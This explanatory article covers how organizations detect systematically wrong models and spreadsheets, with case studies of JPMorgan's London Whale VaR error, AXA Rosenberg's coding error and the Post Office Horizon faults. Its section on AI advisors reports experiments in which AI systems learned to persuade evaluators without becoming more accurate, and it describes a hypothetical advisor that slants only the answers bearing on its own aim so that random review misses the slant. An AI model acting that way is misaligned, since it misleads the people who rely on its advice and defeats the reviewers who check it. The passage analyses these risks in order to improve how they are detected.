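# How organizations detect and recover from systematically wrong analytical tools

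## What a systematically wrong tool is and how its fault can come to light

An *analytical tool* is a spreadsheet, model, forecasting system or AI system whose output people use to judge or decide. Banks set trading limits with risk models, ministries allocate money with spreadsheets, hospitals rank patients with scores, and managers now put questions to AI systems. All such tools are wrong some of the time, but a few are wrong in the same direction for months or years without their users noticing. The evidence on how users eventually find out comes from official inquiries, performance records, audits, re-analysis by outsiders, experiments and, most recently, tests in which researchers deliberately plant a fault in an AI model.

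This definition depends on how a tool is used, and some official definitions are narrower. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with other US bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, rule-based software and, for now, generative and agentic AI. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2024) considers it good practice to test even calculators and home-made applications if they support business decisions. The wider view is more convincing, because acting on a wrong number is just as risky when the number comes from simple arithmetic.

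### Systematic and random error

A *systematic error* leans the same way each time, so that averaging many outputs does not remove it. Random error scatters. Suppose two forecasters predict a company's sales growth, in percent, over four quarters:

| Quarter | Actual | Forecast A | Error of A | Forecast B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 8 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
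| 3 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 5 | +1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 | 0 |

Both forecasts miss by an average of 2 points, ignoring sign, but only B's errors cancel out over the year. Statisticians express this difference by splitting the average squared error into bias squared plus variance, which gives 4 + 0 for A and 0 + 5 for B. A therefore scores better on this common measure despite its systematic fault.

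Real tools have both kinds of error at once. If a forecast leans 2 points low and also scatters as B does, it will sometimes come out too high, so a single quarter is weak evidence of the lean. Someone has to average the errors over many quarters. Over 16 independent quarters, the scatter in the average shrinks to about half a point, and the lean becomes clear.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied the same split to AI models by asking a model each question at least 30 times. They found that errors became more scattered as models reasoned longer and, in several settings, as they got larger. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object to the measure because its formula counts nearly all of a model's remaining error as scatter whenever the model's most common answer is right. A model that answers correctly eight times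 in nine therefore gets the worst possible score for inconsistency. On four other measures, the larger models in the same three families were more consistent.

The objection seems sound insofar as the trend with size depends on the formula. Another result from Graham and colleagues matters more to people who rely on AI advice. They asked leading models 175 clear-cut questions 20 times each, and the models took on average the equivalent of 1.06 different positions per question. Answers to less clear-cut questions may well vary more. But when a model is this consistent, asking again is a poor check, because the model will repeat a systematic error with the same confidence as a correct answer.

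### Four sources of fault

The simplest source of systematic error is a mistake in entering a sound method as a formula or code, such as a range that stops one row short or a missing minus sign. A JPMorgan risk model contained mistakes like these in 2012, the year of the bank's notorious trading loss. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide for analysts across British government, calls checking that an analysis meets its specification *verification*, and separately calls checking that it suits how people use it *validation*.

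A tool can pass verification and still rest on a wrong assumption. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a well-known case from American healthcare in which a model selected patients for extra care, using healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) attributes the use of cost to the data available, since health systems collect much of their data for billing.

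Other tools work well where their builders tested them and badly elsewhere. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to install it in the 737 MAX-8. The new installation differed in important ways, which Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Although this was flight equipment, people make the same inference about analytical tools when they use a forecasting model in a new market. The Federal Reserve warns banks that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

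Finally, people can shape a tool to give the answer they want. For example, an analyst with three defensible growth assumptions might try each until the project meets the threshold for approval. Every formula is right and every assumption is documented. This source of error differs from the others because somebody gains from the error and so has a reason to leave it alone. Bank regulators have long tried to guard against this. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the 2026 guidance replaced, attributed model risk to only two causes, fundamental errors and wrong use, but it also called for the people who validate a model to have no stake in whether it is found valid.

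### Value-at-Risk and the usual checks

Banks have kept unusually good records on *Value-at-Risk*, or VaR, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 5 in 100. One way to calculate it is to apply the price changes from each of the last 100 trading days to today's portfolio and rank the 100 results from worst to best. If the sixth-worst result is a loss of $10 million, then five losses were larger and the VaR is $10 million. VaR does not indicate how large those five losses might be.

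JPMorgan Chase reported an average one-day VaR of $40 million in its annual report for 2025, using a method based on price changes over the previous 12 months. The method assumes that those changes are representative of tomorrow's, so the figure is low after a calm year, regardless of what the market does next.

A *backtest* compares a model's past predictions with what then happened, and an *exception* is a day on which the actual loss exceeded the reported VaR. At a rate of 5 in 100 days, JPMorgan Chase could expect about 13 exceptions in the 259 days of its 2025 backtest, and it had 12. A model that understated risk would tend to produce too many, though how many are too many is a separate statistical question. To compare like with like, the bank leaves out fees and the results of new trades during the day, because the VaR figure comes from the day before.

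In a *parallel run*, an organization uses an old and a new tool side by side for a time and explains the differences in their results. JPMorgan Chase published a similar comparison. It refined the data behind one of its value-at-risk (VaR) models in April 2025 and calculated that the new data would have lowered its average VaR for 2024 by $2 million, from $47 million.

*Model validation*, as banks use the term, is broader than any one of these checks. People other than the model's builders examine whether it is sound and works as intended. The Federal Reserve divides this work into studying the model's design, comparing its results with actual outcomes, and monitoring it over time. It generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it, when the fewest outcomes are available for comparison.

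### AI advisors, and what "misaligned" adds

An *AI advisor* is an AI system that gives analysis or recommendations to people who make the final decision. Those people are the safeguard against its mistakes, and how well they catch them depends partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

An AI advisor can have any of the four faults above, but it can also be misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned model as one that acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. A *misaligned AI advisor* is therefore one whose advice serves an aim other than the one its users and developers intend. This can happen without anyone wanting it. In one experiment described in the report, AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them more often,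 although the answers were right no more often than before. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

Both experiments resemble earlier cases. Evaluators' approval was a proxy for correctness, much as cost was for illness, and the coin agent met conditions that its training had not covered. The errors can fall in different places, however. A mistyped formula distorts every result that uses it, whoever gains or loses, but an advisor with an aim of its own could give sound advice on most questions and slant only the few answers that bear on that aim. A reviewer who sampled its answers at random would then find mostly good work.

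Slanted advice also doesn't have to look like a mistake. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers to users' questions. The obviously incorrect answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly incorrect ones were less conspicuously wrong and had more technical detail, which readers usually take as a sign of expertise. Advice can be slanted even when every statement in it is true, because of which facts come first and which are missing.

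### Detection channels

A *detection channel* is the route by which a fault first becomes known. Seven of them cover most known cases.

| Channel | What gives the fault away | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with outcomes | Predictions keep missing on the same side | Outcomes arrive late or never |
| A second tool | Two tools disagree about the same case | Both have the same flaw |
| Inspection | A reader finds the wrong formula or assumption | Nobody can see inside the tool, or follow it |
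| An insider | A builder or user knows and speaks up | The insider keeps quiet, or managers do nothing |
| People harmed by the output | Complaints, appeals, lawsuits | They do not know that a tool was involved |
| Outside researchers or journalists | Their own analysis gives a different result | They cannot get the data |
| Trading partners with money at stake | They value the same contract and dispute the price | Nobody is on the other side |

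A second tool is useful as a check on the first only to the extent that the two are independent. The Federal Reserve asks banks to watch for models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods, because one flaw can then affect several models at once. Similarly, two AI advisors with similar training may agree because they share a flaw.

Inspecting a tool depends on access to its workings and practice in finding faults. Vendors may withhold code, and the Government Analysis Function says AI models are usually black boxes, whose inner workings are hard to see or understand. For ordinary models, it describes how one British ministry trains its reviewers on a deliberately sabotaged model.

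People inside an organization may know about a fault, but often nothing is done about it. Kroll and colleagues argue that in disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, some people knew of the hazard beforehand and the organization did not act. An engineer may therefore know about a fault that the board has never heard of. Outsiders sometimes have more effect. Many American cities used a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, to decide which homeless people got housing first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that after evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, the questionnaire's developer announced that cities should phase it out. By the time a tool is withdrawn, its decisions have already affected people, which raises the question of *redress*, meaning correcting those decisions and compensating the people they harmed.

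### Undiscovered faults and hidden outcomes

Historical cases include only the faults that somebody found, and careful reading cannot correct for this. If comparison with outcomes exposed 30 of 100 faulty tools and insiders exposed another 10, the other 60 would go unnoticed. A historian with only the 40 known cases would conclude that outcomes expose three-quarters of faults, when they exposed only 30 of the 100. The known cases probably also overrepresent large, sudden losses, because those prompt inquiries and a small, steady bias does not. Reported times to discovery also leave out every fault that is still undetected. Researchers who plant faults themselves avoid this problem because they know how many there are to find, but they have to work in artificial settings.

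The other gap arises inside the organization. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) calls this situation *selective labels* and gives two parallels. A court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant, and a hospital gets a definite diagnosis only for the patients it tested.

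*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports rare data on how bad-loan rates differ between accepted applicants and applicants as a whole. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way, 39% did, so its scoring evidently helped. But a lender that checks its scoring only on accepted applicants will overrate it. Monedo could check its scoring on the full range of applicants only because it had approved some at random.

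The blind spot is also one-sided, because a wrong acceptance shows up later as a default, while a wrong refusal leaves no trace. Valdrighi and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme example. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model gives nine in ten of them a low score, so the lender accepts only the remaining tenth, all of whom repay. Retraining on their records pushes the model to its most extreme setting, so more data of the same kind makes the fault worse. Records on every applicant would instead have moved the model to the point where both groups get the same score. A company that follows an AI advisor's recommendation against a hire or an investment likewise has no record of how it would have turned out.

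Even complete outcome data can mislead if the tool's use has changed the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although their tumours respond better to it and they are the patients it would have helped. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model appears to distinguish long survivors from short ones as well as before or better. Conversely, if doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and treat them successfully, many of the predicted attacks never happen, and the model scores worse in a backtest.

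## The inquiry into JPMorgan's risk model of 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. While the position was growing, the trading unit measured its risk with a new value-at-risk (VaR) model that gave about half the figure of the old one. The case is unusually well documented. The bank's own task force reported on it in January 2013, and that March the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a 300-page staff report, along with emails and recorded calls from inside the bank. The two inquiries agree on most of the events but less on what people intended.

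### The order to cut capital and the January breach

The losses arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which mainly invested customers' deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $400 billion at the end of 2011. The office also held a portfolio of credit default swaps, which work much like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. The bank intended this portfolio to gain value when its own borrowers got into trouble. Traders state the size of such a portfolio as its *notional* amount, roughly the sum insured, which is far larger than the premiums.

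In December 2011 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told the office to shrink the portfolio. New international rules were about to raise the bank's capital requirement, which depends on its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier holdings count for more. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) recounts that the traders also had to keep the cost of shrinking low and preserve their chance of profiting from bankruptcies. To meet all these demands, the head trader, Bruno Iksil, proposed buying more protection on risky companies and paying for it by selling protection on safer ones. The portfolio instead grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

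A unit can also lower its risk-weighted assets by calculating them differently. According to an internal email from December 2011, model changes would cut the portfolio's total by an estimated $7 billion, including $0.5 billion from VaR. In January the office calculated a total of $20.9 billion, while the bank's central modelling group had calculated an average of $40.3 billion for December.

The new VaR model was part of this effort. The office requested it, and it was built by one of the office's modellers, who had never designed a VaR model before.

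Before the new model was ready, the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days and pushed the whole bank above the firm-wide limit of $125 million. An internal explanation of the breach traced the rise to contracts that the traders had been adding since the end of December, so the old model was responding to a real change in the traders' positions. The bank's rules required a unit in breach to start reducing its exposure at once, unless the people responsible for the limit granted a one-off exception. Dimon replied "I approve" to the request for an exception.

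Staff pressed for the new model. One wrote in January of the need to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Another used the figures for 26 January to estimate that the new method would cut the office's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and added: "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday."

The bank first used the model to calculate its figures for Friday 27 January. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the whole bank's VaR fell by $53 million to $108 million, below the limit. In its notice, the bank attributed the drop to the new model.

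The office probably did not invent the new measure to escape its limit, because the project began before the breach. The December estimates already counted on a lower VaR, and staff were hoping for approval of the model around 10 January. But the order to cut capital and the breach both gave the office a reason to want a lower VaR, and no one involved in building the model stood to gain from a higher one.

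### How the formula halved the measured volatility

The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula calculated the daily change in *hazard rates*, which are estimates of how likely a borrower is to default. It should have subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided the result by the average of the two. According to Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, it divided by their sum instead, which is twice the average, so every change came out at half its true size.

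Suppose a hazard rate moves as follows over five days:

| Day | Hazard rate (%) | Change | Change ÷ average | Change ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | | | |
| 2 | 2.20 | +0.20 | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 3 | 2.00 | −0.20 | −9.5% | −4.8% |
| 4 | 1.90 | −0.10 | −5.1% | −2.6% |
| 5 | 2.10 | +0.20 | +10.0% | +5.0% |
| Standard deviation | | | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Halving the changes also halves their standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility. The VaR is based on these past changes, so it falls too. If losses are proportional to the changes, a past day that should have implied a loss of $10 million implies one of $5 million. The ranking of the days stays the same, so the VaR is exactly half what it should be. JPMorgan's portfolio was more complicated, because some of its contracts covered only a slice of the losses on a group of companies, and the value of such a slice does not move in proportion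 to the changes.

An error like this is hard to see in the output because bad days still look worse than good ones, and a chart of the results has the right shape at half the height. More data would not have helped, but a single calculation by hand would have exposed the error. A move from 1.90 to 2.10 is a change of 10% of the average, and the spreadsheet would have given 5%.

### The checks that did not stop it

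The bank's Model Review Group, which had to approve the model, called the manual process "error prone" in a draft report that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published. The reviewers also told the office to re-examine the quality of its data, particularly on days when outside dealers' prices differed widely from those of JPMorgan's own investment bank. They still let the office go ahead with the model. The office had promised to automate the spreadsheets, but nobody verified that it did. By approving the model before these fixes were in place, the reviewers gave up their best means of ensuring that the office made them.

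No one properly compared the two models, although the bank had both totals. In its daily risk emails in January, the bank announced that the new model would reduce the office's VaR on the positions of 18 January by 44%, to $57 million. When two models give such different results for the same positions on the same day, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a parallel run would have obliged somebody to find out which. The bank instead presented the 44% reduction as a forecast of what the change would achieve. In one email, it offered reassurance that the office would now be using the same method as the investment bank, but this did not show that the office had implemented the method correctly.

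The office's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had these emails too. In January, OCC staff wrote that the portfolio would shrink during 2012. By April, some of them were asking why the office's reports had stopped coming. A week after the first press reports, an internal OCC summary nonetheless described the matter as closed. In May, after the losses, an OCC official went back to the emails and pointed out the 44% figure to colleagues. The emails were evidently of little use as a warning because a fall in reported risk gave the OCC no particular reason to read them closely.

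The clearest warning came from a different risk measure. Banks calculate a *comprehensive risk measure* for portfolios of this kind, which estimates a one-year loss so large that it should occur only once in a thousand years. The central modelling group put this loss at $6.3 billion, while the Chief Investment Office's own models put it far below $2 billion. In March a risk manager in the office wrote that the group's results looked like "garbage" because they were two to three times the earlier ones. The modellers replied that the accompanying rise in the capital requirement came entirely from $33 billion of contracts added between January and February. They were told that the $33 billion figure was wrong, but the portfolio tripled over the quarter, so their explanation looks much more plausible.

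The eventual loss of $6.2 billion was close to the measure's figure of $6.3 billion, but this was partly a coincidence. If the measure had been accurate, a loss that large should have been almost unheard of. The measure was still a far better guide than VaR to the portfolio's risk.

When the comprehensive risk measure doubled or tripled, the office's staff questioned the inputs, compared the result with their own models and wrote to the people who had produced it. These were sensible checks, but staff made none of them when VaR halved. A unit that investigates only unwelcome results will tend to find the errors that overstate its risk and keep those that understate it, so its tools will drift towards the answers it prefers even if everyone in it is honest.

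Other limits had little effect. Since mid-January, the portfolio had been over its limit for sensitivity to small changes in credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to riskier borrowers. In February, someone replied, "I have no memory of this limit," and suggested revising it.

According to Zeissler and colleagues, the office's managers heeded only one limit, which applied to the change in the portfolio's value if every credit spread widened by a tenth. Ina Drew, who ran the office, learned on 23 March that the portfolio had exceeded this limit the day before, and ordered the traders to stop. But even this measure depended on whose model was used. In April a modeller elsewhere in the bank put the exposure at $245 million, while the office's own models gave $145 million.

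### How the faults came to light

The first public sign of the problem came on 6 April 2012, when Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a JPMorgan trader, known in the market as the London Whale, held positions so large that they were moving prices. The bank replied that the trades hedged its risks. A week later the strategy had already lost more than $1 billion, but on a call with investors Dimon agreed with an analyst who called the affair a "tempest in a teapot".

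The bank's trading partners also exposed how the traders had understated their losses. Accounting rules require a bank to value its derivatives at a fair price every day, and many firms use the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices. From early 2012 the traders instead chose whichever end of that range made their losses look smaller. The portfolio's notional amount was $157 billion, so a shift of a tenth of a percent of that amount would change its value by $157 million. In March the traders were tracking the gap between their values and the midpoints, and it had reached about $300 million. One of them told a colleague on a recorded call that he could not keep it going. The unit responsible for checking valuations and the bank's controller both reviewed the prices, and neither objected.

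Several firms on the other side of the contracts valued them differently from JPMorgan and disputed the amount of collateral. When a derivative loses value, the losing party usually has to hand over collateral, so both sides calculate the value and have money at stake in the result. OCC staff wrote of a $700 million dispute. In April someone at JPMorgan remarked that the disputes were not a good sign for the bank's valuation process. The bank eventually settled by accepting the other firms' prices.

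The false prices also weakened backtesting, the most obvious check on the VaR model. A halved VaR would normally fail a backtest before long, but the traders were also understating the losses it was tested against. For 10 April, they first reported a loss of $5.7 million, then $394.7 million.

The journalists and trading partners made the bank look again, but they could not have found the formula error themselves because they had no access to the spreadsheets. The bank set up its task force in early May, and by 10 May it had replaced the new model with the old one. Its quarterly report that day raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67 million published in April to $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported.

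The bank found the formula error only after it had decided to stop using the model, according to the task force's own chronology, which Dear Analyst's *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (2020) quotes. The error, in the calculation of changes in hazard rates, was the most significant of the further errors the bank discovered after that decision. The bank had used the model for about 15 weeks without finding it. Zeissler and colleagues are less specific, writing that the discovery of errors caused the bank to go back to the old model.

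Staff did find a smaller error in April, when they noticed that a problem with market data had lowered the portfolio's VaR by about $10 million on five business days. They corrected the figure for those days but apparently did not look for other errors. The public learned of the formula error from the task force's report in January 2013, and the trade press, including Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), treated it as a familiar kind of spreadsheet mistake.

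### The aftermath

JPMorgan replaced the model in days but took the rest of the year to get out of the positions. Other investors knew roughly what the bank held and traded against it, and its losses kept growing until December.

The bank changed its account of the valuations as its investigation went on. In June a senior executive insisted to the OCC that the bank had not misstated its prices. This puzzled the regulator's staff, because the bank had settled the disputes at its trading partners' prices. On 13 July, after the task force found evidence that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith, the bank restated its first-quarter results, reducing revenue by $660 million and net income by $459 million. On the same day, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems as poor.

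Drew retired in May 2012, and in July the bank dismissed Iksil and his two immediate superiors. The US Department of Justice later indicted one of those superiors and a junior trader, while Iksil reached an agreement with the government and avoided charges. In autumn 2013 the bank paid American and British regulators $1.02 billion in penalties and admitted wrongdoing in some of the settlements. The bank merged the Chief Investment Office with its treasury department in 2014.

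The bank and its critics also disagreed over what it should have told investors. The results it published on 13 April gave the new model's VaR without mentioning the change. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission that December, Braunstein argued that the bank had no model change to disclose, because the change was interim and the bank had reversed it by the time it filed its quarterly report in May. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* reproduces a press account of the letter. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations classed its evidence on the April statements as evidence of misinformation to investors, regulators and the public. Braunstein's argument may have had some legal merit, but anyone who compared the April figure with those of earlier quarters would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the bank's risk.

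After returning to the old model, JPMorgan changed how it measured the portfolio again. By April 2013 it was using at least its fourth VaR formula for these positions since January 2012, according to a report reposted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). The bank said it wanted consistency with similar products in its investment bank, much the same reason staff had given for the failed model.

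### How much of the loss the formula explains

*JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported that, within days of the bank's announcement in May 2012, experts disagreed over whether VaR had contributed to the loss. There are two effects to estimate: how much the formula error lowered the VaR, and how much the lower VaR contributed to the loss.

The formula error may account for most of the fall in VaR. It halved the changes used in the calculation, and the resulting VaR was about half the old figure. If the portfolio responded roughly in proportion to those changes, the new method with a correct formula would have given much the same answer as the old one, and the office would have remained over its limit. This inference is rough because the model contained other errors and much of the portfolio did not respond in proportion. Separating the effect of the new design from that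 of the error would require rerunning the model on the same days with the formula corrected.

A correct VaR would probably have brought the confrontation over the trades forward, perhaps by several weeks, during which the traders were still adding to the position. On the old method, the office's VaR averaged $129 million over the first quarter, which alone exceeded the $125 million limit for the entire bank. The breach would probably have continued for much of the quarter, and senior executives would have had to keep granting exceptions. They might have done so, given that Dimon had approved one in January and the office had ignored its limit on spread sensitivity for weeks. But Drew stopped the trading within a day of a breach that she took seriously, and a VaR breach was conspicuous because it went up to the chief executive.

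The bank could have prevented much of this without finding the formula error. A VaR limit restricts positions only through the model, so when a new model halves the measured risk, the same limit allows roughly twice the positions. If the bank had cut the limit by 44% on the day it adopted the model, the traders could have taken about the same positions as before. The bank left the limit unchanged, a management decision that would have mattered even if every formula had been correct.

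The bank's task force concentrated on poor execution: an inexperienced modeller, a hurried review and managers who did not report problems to their superiors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations placed the VaR emails under the heading of disregarded limits and treated the change of model as one way the office avoided those limits. A dispute arose over whether the formula error was deliberate, but the answer seems to matter little. Forensic Legibility argues that the basic problem was letting a unit propose changes to the measure that determined whether it was within its limits. This is persuasive because an error in the office's favour was just as likely to survive whether or not it was deliberate.

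The misstated prices probably delayed the response more than the formula did, since executives who overlook a risk figure usually notice a loss. The losses themselves came from the strategy, because the protection the office had bought lost value faster than the protection it had sold.

Even a perfect VaR would have described that strategy poorly. VaR estimates the loss over one day, but the office could not have sold its holdings that quickly. Its position in one index alone was $82 billion, or 10 to 15 days of the entire market's trading in that index. The final loss was 48 times the corrected average VaR. VaR also does not show which events would cause a loss. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale F* (Zeissler, Girardi and Metrick, 2019) describes an analysis that Dimon and Braunstein received on 11 April. It showed that the portfolio would lose $163 million if credit spreads widened by a tenth,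 although the portfolio had been meant to gain in those conditions.

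## Inquiries into tools kept in use after warnings

JPMorgan's staff identified the formula error only after the bank had decided to stop using its model. In four other cases, somebody noticed the problem months or years before the organization admitted it. An American investment firm hid a coding error from its clients. The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its software could create, and the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions of a model that had correctly shown a danger. Regulators, courts and public inquiries later worked out who had known what.

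### AXA Rosenberg's investment model

AXA Rosenberg managed institutions' money using a computer model that chose shares largely without human involvement. One part rated companies on their earnings and valuation. Another, the risk model, estimated how far a portfolio was exposed to shocks that hit many shares at once, such as trouble in one industry or country. An optimizer then weighed the ratings against the risk estimates and recommended a portfolio.

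In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some risk estimates arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 20% could arrive as 0.20 instead of 20, so the optimizer treated it as a hundredth of its true size. The decimals included the estimates for shocks common to many shares, so these shocks barely counted. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), nobody independent checked the programmers' code. Simulations the firm ran before the launch did not reveal the error.

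Clients noticed the symptoms first, complaining that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much of certain industries. By early 2009, a team in London was testing the model because of these complaints. That June, an employee working on the next version of the risk model compared it with the existing one, got unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. This was in effect a parallel run, and it worked because the employee looked for the cause of the difference instead of assuming that the new version was better.

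The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the company. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), which concerns Rosenberg personally, he said the correction should wait for the new version, told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet, and ruled out informing the global chief investment officer.

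To judge whether a delay in correcting the error was acceptable, the firm needed to know how much the error was costing its clients, but Rosenberg did not ask for any analysis of this. There can be good reasons to delay a correction. Every change to a working model carries some risk, and a new version was on its way.

The error could be kept secret because only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code. The London team still came close to finding it by testing how the model behaved, and in early September some of the staff admitted to the team that the error existed. Later that month the firm's investment committee authorized a change that corrected the error in American portfolios, although some members did not know about the error. In October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg answered that he was "not aware of significant"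 mistakes.

The chief executive learned of the error in late November 2009 from an employee who felt compelled to report it. The SEC (2012) later credited a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive. The firm then investigated until mid-March 2010. SEC examiners arrived on 31 March for an inspection they had announced earlier, and the firm told them about the error at the end of that day. It told its clients on 15 April, almost ten months after the employee's discovery and three years after the programmers' mistake.

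Until then, the firm had blamed market volatility. This was plausible because the error was active throughout the 2008 financial crisis, and even the SEC attributes the poor performance only partly to the error. Clients could not distinguish a bad model from a bad market by looking at their returns. Their complaint about industry concentration was better evidence of a bad model, since the model was supposed to limit such concentration. The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm and Rosenberg both settled without admitting or denying the findings, so nobody has tested this account at trial.

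### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Britain's Post Office, which began introducing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. They regularly counted their cash and stock and compared the result with Horizon's total. If they had less than the total, the Post Office generally expected them to make up the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Although Horizon was bookkeeping software rather than a forecasting model, the Post Office used its totals to judge whether subpostmasters were honest.

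A shortfall can appear in the accounts when no money is missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The Horizon screen seemed to freeze, and each time the subpostmaster pressed enter again, the system recorded the same delivery again. It recorded the delivery four times in all, for a total of £32,000, which left the branch with a false shortfall of £24,000.

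The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists faults in the Post Office's Horizon system and the years in which each occurred. The first fault listed, which came to light in 2010, removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the Post Office's central records. A subpostmaster could believe that the accounts balanced when the Post Office's figures showed money missing. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss the fault and noted that, if it became widely known, branches might lose confidence in Horizon and subpostmasters might use it in court cases where they disputed the figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who had blamed the system for her shortfalls, and the judge sent her to prison.

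Subpostmasters and Fujitsu's own engineers were the first to notice the faults. Subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls from the early years of the system, but each could see only one branch. The engineers recorded faults from many branches in a *Known Error Log*, which helped them deal with later reports of the same problem. A subpostmaster could have learned from the log that other branches had the same trouble, but subpostmasters had no access to it.

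The Post Office's own barrister also warned it in July 2013 that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about known faults in Horizon, which put past convictions in doubt. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people already convicted, and it continued to defend the system in public.

The Post Office argued that Horizon handled enormous numbers of transactions correctly, so a mistake or a theft in the branch was a much more likely cause of any one shortfall. People do miscount cash, and some employees steal, but a system that is right almost all the time can still cause many of the disputed cases. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000, or 10 a month. If dishonesty causes another 10, half of the 20 shortfalls are false, although the software gets 99.9% of accounts right. The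 Post Office needed to know how often Horizon was wrong among the accounts with shortfalls. To estimate this, it would have had to investigate its own system as thoroughly as it investigated subpostmasters.

A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters finally exposed the faults in Horizon. Suing together let them pool their evidence, obtain Fujitsu's records and call a former Fujitsu engineer as a witness. The Post Office contested the case hard, and during the trial on Horizon's reliability it asked the judge to withdraw from the case. In December 2019 it settled and accepted that it had got things wrong in its dealings with some subpostmasters. Days later the High Court (2019) ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults in the system had caused false shortfalls. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in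 Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful evidence. They had represented the subpostmasters, but the judgment supports their conclusion.

The case established that the Horizon software could produce errors, and a public inquiry then examined who had known. The first volume of the inquiry's report, which the retired judge Wyn Williams published in July 2025, concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. Yet the Post Office maintained throughout that Horizon's data was accurate.

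### Robodebt's averaged incomes

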